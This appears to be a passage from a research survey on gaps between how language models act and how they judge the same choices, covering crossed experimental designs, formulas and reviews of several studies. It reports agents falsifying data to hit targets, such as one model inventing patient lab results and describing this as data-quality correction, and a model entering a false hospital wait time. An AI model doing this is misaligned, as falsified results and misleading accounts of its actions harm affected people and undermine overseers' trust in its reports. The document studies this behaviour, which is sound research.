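2. A person checks whether the letter mentions the warning, without seeing any verdict.
3. In a fresh session, the validator query repeats all of this information word for word and shows the letter, without saying who wrote it. It asks two questions: "Does this letter follow the rule?" and "Is it acceptable to send this letter?"
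4. The researcher repeats both prompts several times, with the same room to reason. The judging model also gets letters that do mention the warning, so that a habit of condemning everything would show.

We need to ask the model both whether the letter breaks the rule and whether sending it is fine, because it may answer yes to both, perhaps because it judges the rule unfair to Sam. In that case, the model broke a rule but didn't act against its own judgment. The harder case is a model that leaves out the warning and then answers that nobody should send the letter.

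Starting from this pair, the researcher can change one feature at a time:

| Feature | Change | What it would test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstraction | Ask only "Should reference letters mention written warnings?" | Whether the model makes an exception for Sam |
| Person | Tell the judging model that it wrote the letter | Whether it is easier or harder on its own work |
| Stakes | Remove the manager's hope from both prompts | Whether pressure changes the letter, the verdict or both |
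| Length | Ask the writer only whether to mention the warning | Whether it left out the warning on purpose or lost track of it while writing |
| Options | Let the writer decline or ask the manager first | Whether it broke the rule because it saw no other way to help |
| Naming the value | Add "Consider whether the letter is honest" to the writing prompt | Whether it had overlooked the issue |

Each change should start from the original pair, because two changes made together can cancel each other out. If the model decides to mention the warning in 95% of runs but mentions it in only 70% of full letters, many of the omissions probably come from writing the letter rather than from a decision to leave the warning out.

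Asking about the specific case as well as the general principle shows which of the two the model's conduct departs from. Suppose the model says that letters should mention warnings, writes one that leaves out Sam's, and approves of the result. Its conduct departs from its general principle but agrees with its judgment of this case. It has made an exception, which can be justified. A hospital assistant that supports patient privacy should still tell an ambulance crew about a patient's allergies. A one-sentence principle can't list every such case, so a choice that departs from it isn't necessarily hypocritical. A consistency score can't determine whether Sam's case deserves an exception, because that is an ethical question.

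### The same facts in both roles

Reblitz-Richardson comes close to this design. Each of 248 scenarios has one version that puts the model in the situation and another that describes it in the third person, with the same facts and options. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital's administration office. The average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes, the hospital gets a bonus if the average is below 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. She can report 38 minutes, adjust some hand-filled records to get 29, or ask for an extension. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, judged that Dana should report 38. When the model was in Dana's position, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs.

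Every scenario also has a twin in which harmless details replace the pressure. The main comparison uses 136 scenarios, selected partly because the model sometimes or usually chose the violation in them. These are the average probabilities it gave to the violating option:

| | When acting | When judging | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With pressure | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Without pressure | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

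When nothing was at stake, two thirds of the difference between acting and judging remained. Pressure added about 0.05 to the difference (95% interval 0.02 to 0.09). It also made the model judge the violation more favorably, from 0.16 to 0.26, so much of the change in behavior came with a change in judgment.

The pairs still differ in that the model could reason before judging but had to act by giving a single letter. This may explain much of the difference without pressure. When Reblitz-Richardson had OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reason about the stakes before acting, their choices moved toward their own judgments.

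The role doesn't always produce a gap. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had one, but the test detected none in Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same base model.

In an earlier study that Reblitz-Richardson cites, Strakhov and Claude found that 47.6% of paired choices reversed between the two roles. Reblitz-Richardson used a stricter count and found that, in 19% of the selected scenarios, OLMo-3 usually took the option it had judged wrong. The figures aren't comparable, because the earlier study counted reversals in either direction and ran each prompt once. With one run per prompt, a model that picks the same option 70% of the time in both roles would reverse in 42% of pairs by chance.

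### When a model condemns its own action

Reblitz-Richardson's models judged the options available to Dana, whereas Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) had models judge their own actions in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. Twelve models worked in a test environment with files and command-line tools, where they could reach a performance target by breaking a rule. In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. Another 25 had lab results of 10.5, just above the limit of 10. MiniMax M2.7 replaced their results with invented ones and described this as correcting data quality.

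A panel of models scored each run, and the researchers asked the acting model to judge its own run in a separate query. The panel classified 298 runs from eleven models as intentional violations, and the acting models condemned 247 of them (83%). The share ranged from 60.9% for gpt-oss-20b to 95.7% for Qwen3.6-Max-Preview. GPT-5.5 condemned 14 of its 17. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations to judge.

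When a model is given the full record of what it did and rejects its own action, the disagreement is much harder to explain away than a gap between a stated principle and a choice. The model can't have been judging a different case, because it had the record. The action also can't be defended as an exception to a general principle, because the model judged that particular case.

The percentages cover only runs that the panel had already condemned. A model that condemned everything would score 100%, so the rate at which models condemn their own acceptable runs should be reported too. Judging also still differs from acting, because the judging model reads a finished record, while the agent had a target to reach and many steps to complete. The role may matter as well, since the models manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission but in only 4.5% in a very similar task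 for a grant renewal. Leaving the role out of the judging prompt could therefore change the verdict.

The description of the action can also change. While acting, MiniMax described the 10.5 results as likely data entry errors. A model that later reads the record may describe the same action as falsifying patient data and condemn it. That disagreement might mean that the agent had convinced itself that the excuse was true, not that it knew the excuse was false.

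One way to test this is to stop the run just before the decisive command and make two copies of everything the agent has seen and written. In the first copy, the researcher asks whether it would be acceptable to run the command that changes the 25 results. In the second, the agent continues without being asked. If the model repeatedly says no in the first copy and runs the command in the second, a missed fact or a lack of hindsight can't explain the disagreement. The question could still have made the model notice that the excuse was false. To check that, the researcher can ask the question in the second copy too and then let the agent continue. If the agent answers "no" and runs the command anyway, it has acted against a judgment it had just made about the same action under the same description.

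## How to estimate what share of the gap comes from format

Writing a letter and answering "Yes" or "No" differ in format as well as role, so either difference could explain why a model's letter and its verdict disagree. Separating the two effects requires a *crossed design*, in which the model both generates and judges in every format.

### Four ways to ask about one letter

In the example of the reference letter for Sam, who received a written warning, the model's reply amounts to either "mention the warning" or "leave it out", however the researcher asks.

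| | Free text | Options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generating | Write the letter. | You are writing the letter. Do you send version A or version B? |
| Judging | What should a letter for Sam say about his record? | Which version should the writer send, A or B? |

Only one of the two versions mentions the warning. All four prompts contain the same facts and rule and allow the same amount of reasoning.

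- Comparing the two generating prompts, or the two judging prompts, isolates format.
- Comparing generating with judging in the same column isolates role.
- Comparing the written letter with the judge's choice of A or B mixes format and role. Most tests of GV-consistency make a comparison of this kind.

The researcher gives the options in both orders, writes each prompt in several wordings and runs every version more than once. With three wordings and five runs, each free-text prompt takes 15 replies and each options prompt takes 30. The total across all the prompts is 90 replies per case, or 18,000 for 200 cases like Sam's.

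### How two sources of disagreement combine

Many researchers have only the mixed comparison, but they can estimate the effect of role with a short calculation if they can also measure the effect of format alone. Let a be the probability that changing the format flips the answer, and b the probability that changing the role flips it.

1. The mixed comparison changes both. Because there are only two possible answers, two flips cancel out.
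2. The model therefore disagrees with itself only if exactly one of the changes flips the answer.
3. If the flips are independent, format alone flips it with probability a(1 − b), and role alone with probability b(1 − a).
4. Adding these gives the total disagreement, d:

d = a + b − 2ab

Solving for b gives the residual gap:

b = (d − a) / (1 − 2a)

Suppose the mixed comparison shows disagreement on 25% of cases, and changing only the format produces disagreement on 14%. The residual gap is then (0.25 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.28), or about 15%. Subtracting 14 from 25 would give 11%, which is too low because it ignores the cases where two flips cancelled out.

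The share of the 25% disagreement that comes from format depends on how it is calculated. Matching the formats would reduce the disagreement from 25% to 15%, which suggests that format accounts for 39% of it. But format alone produces 14% disagreement, which is 56% of the total. The two shares differ because the effects of format and role overlap, so reporting the 14% and the 15% is clearer than dividing the 25% between format and role.

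The same formula extends to more than two sources, because it can also be written as

1 − 2d = (1 − 2a) × (1 − 2b)

Each additional source adds another factor. When chance agreement is 50%, each factor is also a chance-corrected agreement score, so the overall score is the product of the individual scores. In the example, 0.72 × 0.69 ≈ 0.50.

Suppose two runs of any given prompt disagree 6% of the time. Both the 25% and the 14% include this variation, so it cancels out when the researcher divides 0.50 by 0.72. Correcting the 15% for it would therefore remove it twice. A direct comparison of single answers from the two roles would include the variation and show disagreement of about 19%.

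The formula applies only to questions with two possible answers. With four options, a model can flip from A to B and then from B to C, so a second flip often doesn't return it to A.

### When format and role aren't independent

Format and role often affect the same cases. A model with a firm view of Sam's letter will probably give the same answer however the researcher asks, while a model with a weak preference may change its answer when either the format or the role changes.

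Suppose the model never changes its answer on half of the cases. All of the flips then occur in the other half, where format flips 28% of answers and the answers in the mixed comparison disagree 50% of the time. Within that half, the formula gives (0.50 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.56) = 50% for role. That is 25% of all cases, whereas applying the formula to the same overall figures gave 15%.

The estimate also depends on the direction of each effect. If judging and the options format both push the model toward mentioning the warning, one rarely reverses a flip caused by the other, so the effect of role is closer to 11%.

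We can limit how often the model's choice between A and B as writer differs from its choice as judge without assuming independence. The two choices differ exactly when one of them, but not both, differs from the written letter. The writer's choice differs from the letter in 14% of cases and the judge's in 25%. If the 14% all fall within the 25%, the two choices differ in 11% of cases. If there is no overlap, they differ in 39%. Settling on 15% within this range requires the assumption of independence.

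A researcher who has run the full crossed design doesn't need that assumption, because comparing the roles in the same format measures the residual gap directly. The direct measurement is also more precise. With 200 cases and no variation between repeat runs, a measured gap of 15% has a 95% interval of about 10% to 20%, while the interval around the calculated 15% is about 8% to 22%, even if independence holds. The formula is still useful for older studies that lack the matched prompts, and for checking whether independence holds. If the direct figure is far from the calculated one, format and role are probably affecting the same cases.

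### A regression with item and prompt effects

A regression can use all 18,000 replies together. It predicts the log-odds that the model's answer is "mention the warning":

log-odds = case + wording + format + role + (format × role) + the case's own response to format and role

The *case* term allows for the model being more inclined to mention the warning for Sam than for someone else, and the *wording* term allows for similar differences between prompts. The *role* term is the average shift when the model judges instead of generates. The *format × role* term measures any difference in that shift between free text and options. Another term can account for option order.

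The regression handles weak preferences because it works with log-odds instead of counting flips. If judging adds 1 to the log-odds of "mention", the probability in a case that starts at −3 rises from 5% to 12%, and the usual answer is still to leave the warning out. In a case that starts at −0.5, the probability rises from 38% to 62%, and the usual answer flips. The regression measures the same shift in both cases.

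The last term in the equation matters when the effect of role varies between cases. If judging makes the model more likely to mention the warning in half the cases and less likely in the other half, the average role effect is close to zero even though many answers change. The regression then estimates a large spread in the role effect across cases. To calculate the residual gap from these results, the researcher predicts the model's usual answer in each role for every case, with the format held fixed, and counts how often the two answers differ.

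Regressions of this kind, called *mixed-effects* models, treat the cases and wordings as samples from larger sets, so the uncertainty in the result reflects variation in both. Three or four wordings are too few for this to work well, as with the intervals described earlier.

### Four explanations of the gap

Researchers disagree about what causes the gap between generating and judging. There are four main explanations:

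- Some tests place extra demands on a model that have nothing to do with the ability they are supposed to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, argue that these demands hide abilities, and more so in smaller models.
- Generating and understanding are partly separate abilities. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes that a model's skill at generating, unlike a person's, may not depend on a matching level of understanding.
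- The model has one belief but reports it inconsistently. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez and colleagues expect that closing the gap would make models "report their underlying beliefs more consistently". The scoring by Li and colleagues fits this view, since it counts every mismatch as an inconsistency.
- The scores being compared shouldn't match in the first place. In their later work on FLORA, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that a generator score also reflects how common a phrase is and how many other valid answers compete with it.

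These explanations can all be partly true. *RankAlign* calls generating and validating distinct problems. But the explanations make different predictions about which models have the largest gap, whether models are better at generating or validating, and whether training one should help the other.

### Does the gap shrink in larger models?

Hu and Frank borrowed the idea of task demands from developmental psychology. Infants of six to nine months can look toward an object when someone names it, well before they can say its name, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand.

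They tested 13 open models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters and no assistant training. Two of their four tests compared *production*, in which the model writes an answer, with *forced choice*, in which the researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers. One used puzzles about sequences of digits, and the other used problems with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. How much is the coat? The tempting answer is $3, but the right one is $1.50.

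Production and forced choice here use the same problem and the same probabilities for what comes next, and the model makes no judgment in either case. In the crossed design's terms, Hu and Frank kept the role fixed and changed the format, so their results show that format alone can produce a gap.

The other two tests compared a direct measurement of probabilities with a question about language, such as which of two sentences is more grammatical. The table shows whether the gap between the easier and the harder method shrank significantly as models grew:

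| Test | Methods compared | Did the gap shrink with size? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digit puzzles | Forced choice and production | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Problems with a tempting answer | Forced choice and production | Not significantly |
| Predicting a passage's last word | Probability and question | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Grammar | Probability and question | Yes (p = 0.046) |

Training had a similar effect to size. Hu and Frank gave OLMo 7B the digit puzzles and the word prediction test at ten points during its training. On both, the easier method gave better results early on, and the harder one partly caught up later.

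Guessing could explain part of the pattern in the digit puzzles. Suppose a small model cannot do the task and picks between two options at random. It scores 50% on forced choice but might score only 2% when it has to write the answer. Hu and Frank measure the gap as a difference in log-odds, which here is 3.9. A better model that scores 80% on forced choice and 60% on written answers has a gap of only 1.0. The gap is smaller for the better model even though the small model had no hidden ability. The digit puzzles had more than two possible answers, so guessing would help less there, but it would still help.

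The grammar test avoids this problem because guessing scores 50% with either method. But its p-value is just below 0.05, and the regression lets effects vary between model families but not between sentences. The word prediction test also avoids the problem, and its result is stronger. The evidence that extra demands hurt small models more is good for questions about language and weaker for production.

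The gap does not necessarily disappear in the largest models. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested only frontier models and still found scores ranging from perfect agreement to worse than guessing. Task demands could still explain some of these results if the tests were demanding even for frontier models, which is plausible for a task like writing a deliberately incomplete explanation. But Hu and Frank say that their notion of a task demand is informal, so almost any gap can count as support for the explanation unless researchers state in advance which prompt is more demanding.

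### Which role does better?

If judging simply demands less than generating, models should be better judges than generators. The evidence goes both ways.

In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) tested pragmatic competence, which is knowing what is appropriate to say in a context. They compared how well models judge whether language is appropriate, as listeners, with how well they produce appropriate language, as speakers. Across three settings, many open and commercial models did substantially better as listeners. Similarly, in an experiment by Davidson and colleagues, models learned to recognize invented facts before they could state them.

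*The Generative AI Paradox* reports the opposite pattern in experiments on language and images, although the results varied by task. Hu and Frank suggest that the answer options may explain this, since they included wrong answers chosen to be hard to reject. Choosing between two nearly identical answers can be harder than writing one. If Hu and Frank are right, the result reflects those options more than any general separation between generating and understanding.

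Newer models also sometimes judge worse than they generate. As mentioned earlier, *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found that reasoning models tended to approve invalid reasoning that reached a valid answer. Every model solved at least 94.7% of the problems. Every model also correctly judged at least 90.5% of solutions with a valid answer and valid reasoning, and at least 97.4% of those where both were invalid. When only the answer was valid, the best model, Claude Fable 5, judged 83.4% correctly.

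The models mostly noticed circular reasoning, but many struggled when the steps were out of order, and all did poorly when steps were missing. Models trained specifically to check reasoning step by step failed in similar ways.

The two scores use different criteria, so the gap between them is weaker evidence for separate abilities than it looks. Solving a problem required only a correct answer, while judging a solution required assessing its reasoning. A model that skips a step but still gets the right answer therefore counts as successful when it generates. Grading the models' own solutions for missing steps would match the criteria, and might show that the models generate incomplete reasoning about as often as they accept it.

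Researchers also disagree about whether models that are better at generating are also better at judging. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) cites one study that found a strong correlation between the two abilities and another that found they don't necessarily align. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different pairs of tasks, and a correlation across models doesn't depend on whether the models score higher on average at generating or judging.

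Neither role is always better. The claim that generation and understanding are separate abilities doesn't predict which will be ahead on a given task, and so far the difficulty of the particular prompts predicts this at least as well.

### When the answer is in the passage

Stored knowledge complicates many of these comparisons because a model may recall a fact in response to one prompt and not to another, as with the invented facts. In *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, Bandyopadhyay (2026) tried to remove this complication by supplying passages that contained the information needed to answer. Two models each answered questions about the passages and then judged their own answers.

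The questions came from four standard datasets:

| Dataset | What the questions require | More accurate role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Finding an answer in a passage, or noticing that there isn't one | Generating |
| DROP | Counting, comparing or calculating with details in a passage | Generating |
| HotpotQA | Combining facts from different documents | Generating |
| MuSiQue | Combining facts over several steps | Judging |

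MuSiQue may be the exception simply because models get more of its questions wrong, which changes what a judging score means. Its questions also take several steps, but that can't be the whole reason, because HotpotQA requires combining facts too.

Suppose the judging score is the share of verdicts that are right. A model that approves all its answers then gets the same score for judging as for generating. If 90% of its answers are right, 90% of its approvals are too. To score higher as a judge, it has to reject more bad answers than good ones, which is hard when few of its answers are bad.

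Suppose a model's verdicts are 85% accurate on both correct and incorrect answers. On an easy dataset where it answers 90% of questions correctly, it looks slightly better at generating than judging. On a hard dataset where it answers 40% correctly, it looks much better at judging. Since the model judges equally well on both, the pattern in the table could come from the difficulty of the datasets. The table does show that self-checking adds little on the easier datasets, since approving every answer would have produced at least as many correct verdicts.

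Bandyopadhyay also looked at *attention*, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes as the model processes the text. When judging, the models gave the passage three to five times less attention than when generating, and they gave very little to the answer they were assessing. This suggests that the verdicts came partly from something other than comparing the answer with the passage, such as a general tendency to approve.

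But attention weights are only indirect evidence. A token with a low weight can still affect the output, and information from the passage can reach the verdict through other tokens, such as those in the question. A stronger test is to change one fact in the passage so that the answer becomes wrong, and see whether the verdict changes. If the model still approves the answer, it isn't checking the answer against the passage.

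The study is a useful control for stored knowledge, though supplying a passage doesn't erase what a model already knows about its subject. It also doesn't separate the effect of format from the effect of role, because writing an answer and judging it differ in both. The study covers only two models and questions with short answers, so it's hard to say how far the result extends to advice or conduct.

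### Does training one role help the other?

If a model's generations and verdicts reflect the same belief, training that improves the belief should improve both. Bandyopadhyay tested this with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Training the models to generate made them accept too many answers when judging, and training them to judge made their generations worse.

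This counts against a simple version of the one-belief explanation but doesn't refute it. A model might keep the same belief and acquire a new habit of saying yes. Training on one narrow task can also damage a model's performance on others for reasons unrelated to belief.

*RankAlign* includes a similar test that gave mixed results. Besides the main method, which fits verdicts to generations, Rodriguez and colleagues tried the reverse and trained Gemma-2-2B's generator to rank answers the way its validator did. These are the results, multiplied by 100:

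| Task | Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Category membership | Correlation | 76.4 | 87.1 |
| | Reciprocal rank of correct answers | 19.4 | 43.1 |
| | Validator AUROC | 97.0 | 95.6 |
| Word substitution | Correlation | 58.4 | 47.1 |
| | Reciprocal rank of correct answers | 17.9 | 19.2 |
| | Validator AUROC | 86.1 | 72.4 |

On category membership, the model's answers improved a lot, so its verdicts seem to have contained information that it wasn't using to generate answers. We would expect this if it had one belief and expressed it badly when generating. On word substitution, the answers barely improved and the verdicts got much worse.

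The improvement may also have come from learning which kind of answer was expected. Before training, the model could continue "A poodle is a kind of" with "dog", which is right but isn't the listed answer. Training on categories may have taught it to give answers like "mammal" instead. When Rodriguez and colleagues trained the same model directly on correct answers and verdicts, the reciprocal rank rose further, to 72.7, and much of that gain may have the same explanation. If so, the original gap came partly from an ambiguous prompt.

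In their 2026 work on FLORA, Rodriguez and colleagues don't claim that language models have a single stable belief. They add that even if a model had one, the prompts might not elicit it, so their formula is a standard to train toward, not a description of what happens inside a model.

The argument that raw scores shouldn't match is sound, and as reported earlier, correcting for frequency usually raised the correlation. But the correlation stayed well below 1, so phrase frequency isn't the only cause. Frequency also can't explain the disagreements in the crossed design when both roles use options. There the model picks "A" or "B" instead of writing out an answer, so how common the answer's phrasing is matters much less.

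### What would count as a conflict

The crossed design can show that role makes a difference. That difference counts as a conflict between a model's judgment and its behavior only if it meets four conditions.

1. **It survives matched formats.** The model disagrees with itself even when both roles have the same options, facts and room to reason. Averaging over both orders and several wordings makes sure that neither explains the disagreement.

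2. **It recurs on the same items.** Suppose the model leaves out Sam's warning in five runs out of five and judges in five out of five that the letter should mention it. If it answered at random in both roles, this would happen once in 1,024 cases, so we'd expect about 0.2 such cases among 200. A researcher who finds 20 can rule out random answers as the cause. It's best to confirm them with new runs, since choosing the most striking cases from a large set always exaggerates the effect.

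3. **It has a consistent direction.** If the model is acting against its judgment to please the manager, it should leave out warnings that it thinks belong in the letter. It should rarely do the reverse. Among 30 cases with stable disagreement, a split of 24 to 6 or stronger in the predicted direction has a probability of less than 1 in 1,000 if both directions are equally likely. The researcher has to predict the direction beforehand, and also needs cases in which the pressure favors mentioning the warning. Otherwise, a general habit of answering "mention" when judging would produce the same split.

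4. **Error rates don't explain it.** As shown earlier, a model that is right 90% of the time in each role will disagree with itself in 18% of pairs if its errors are independent. The residual gap of 15% in the invented example would fail this condition. One remedy is to keep only the cases in which the model reliably writes a proper letter when told to mention the warning, and reliably recognizes both good and bad letters from other writers.

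All four are necessary because each rules out a different explanation. A model could meet the first three if it always omits the same step when generating a calculation and always detects the omission when checking. Its disagreement would be stable, one-sided and present even when the formats match, but the cause would be a mistake it can't avoid while generating.

None of the studies described so far meets all four conditions. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that most disagreements recurred on repeat runs, but they compared written text with yes-or-no verdicts and had no measure of accuracy in each role. Their ten yes-or-no tests were designed so that every disagreement is a rejection, so we can learn little from its direction. The difference that Sieker and Zarrieß found has a fairly consistent direction, but it is a difference in accuracy. A model that writes worse than it judges will reject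 some of its own work without any conflict. In Bandyopadhyay's study, the direction changed from one dataset to another.

Tests of conduct come closer, because sending an honest letter or reporting a true waiting time is rarely too hard for a model. Reblitz-Richardson's comparison of acting and judging used the same facts and options for both, but it fails the first condition because the model could reason before judging but not before acting.
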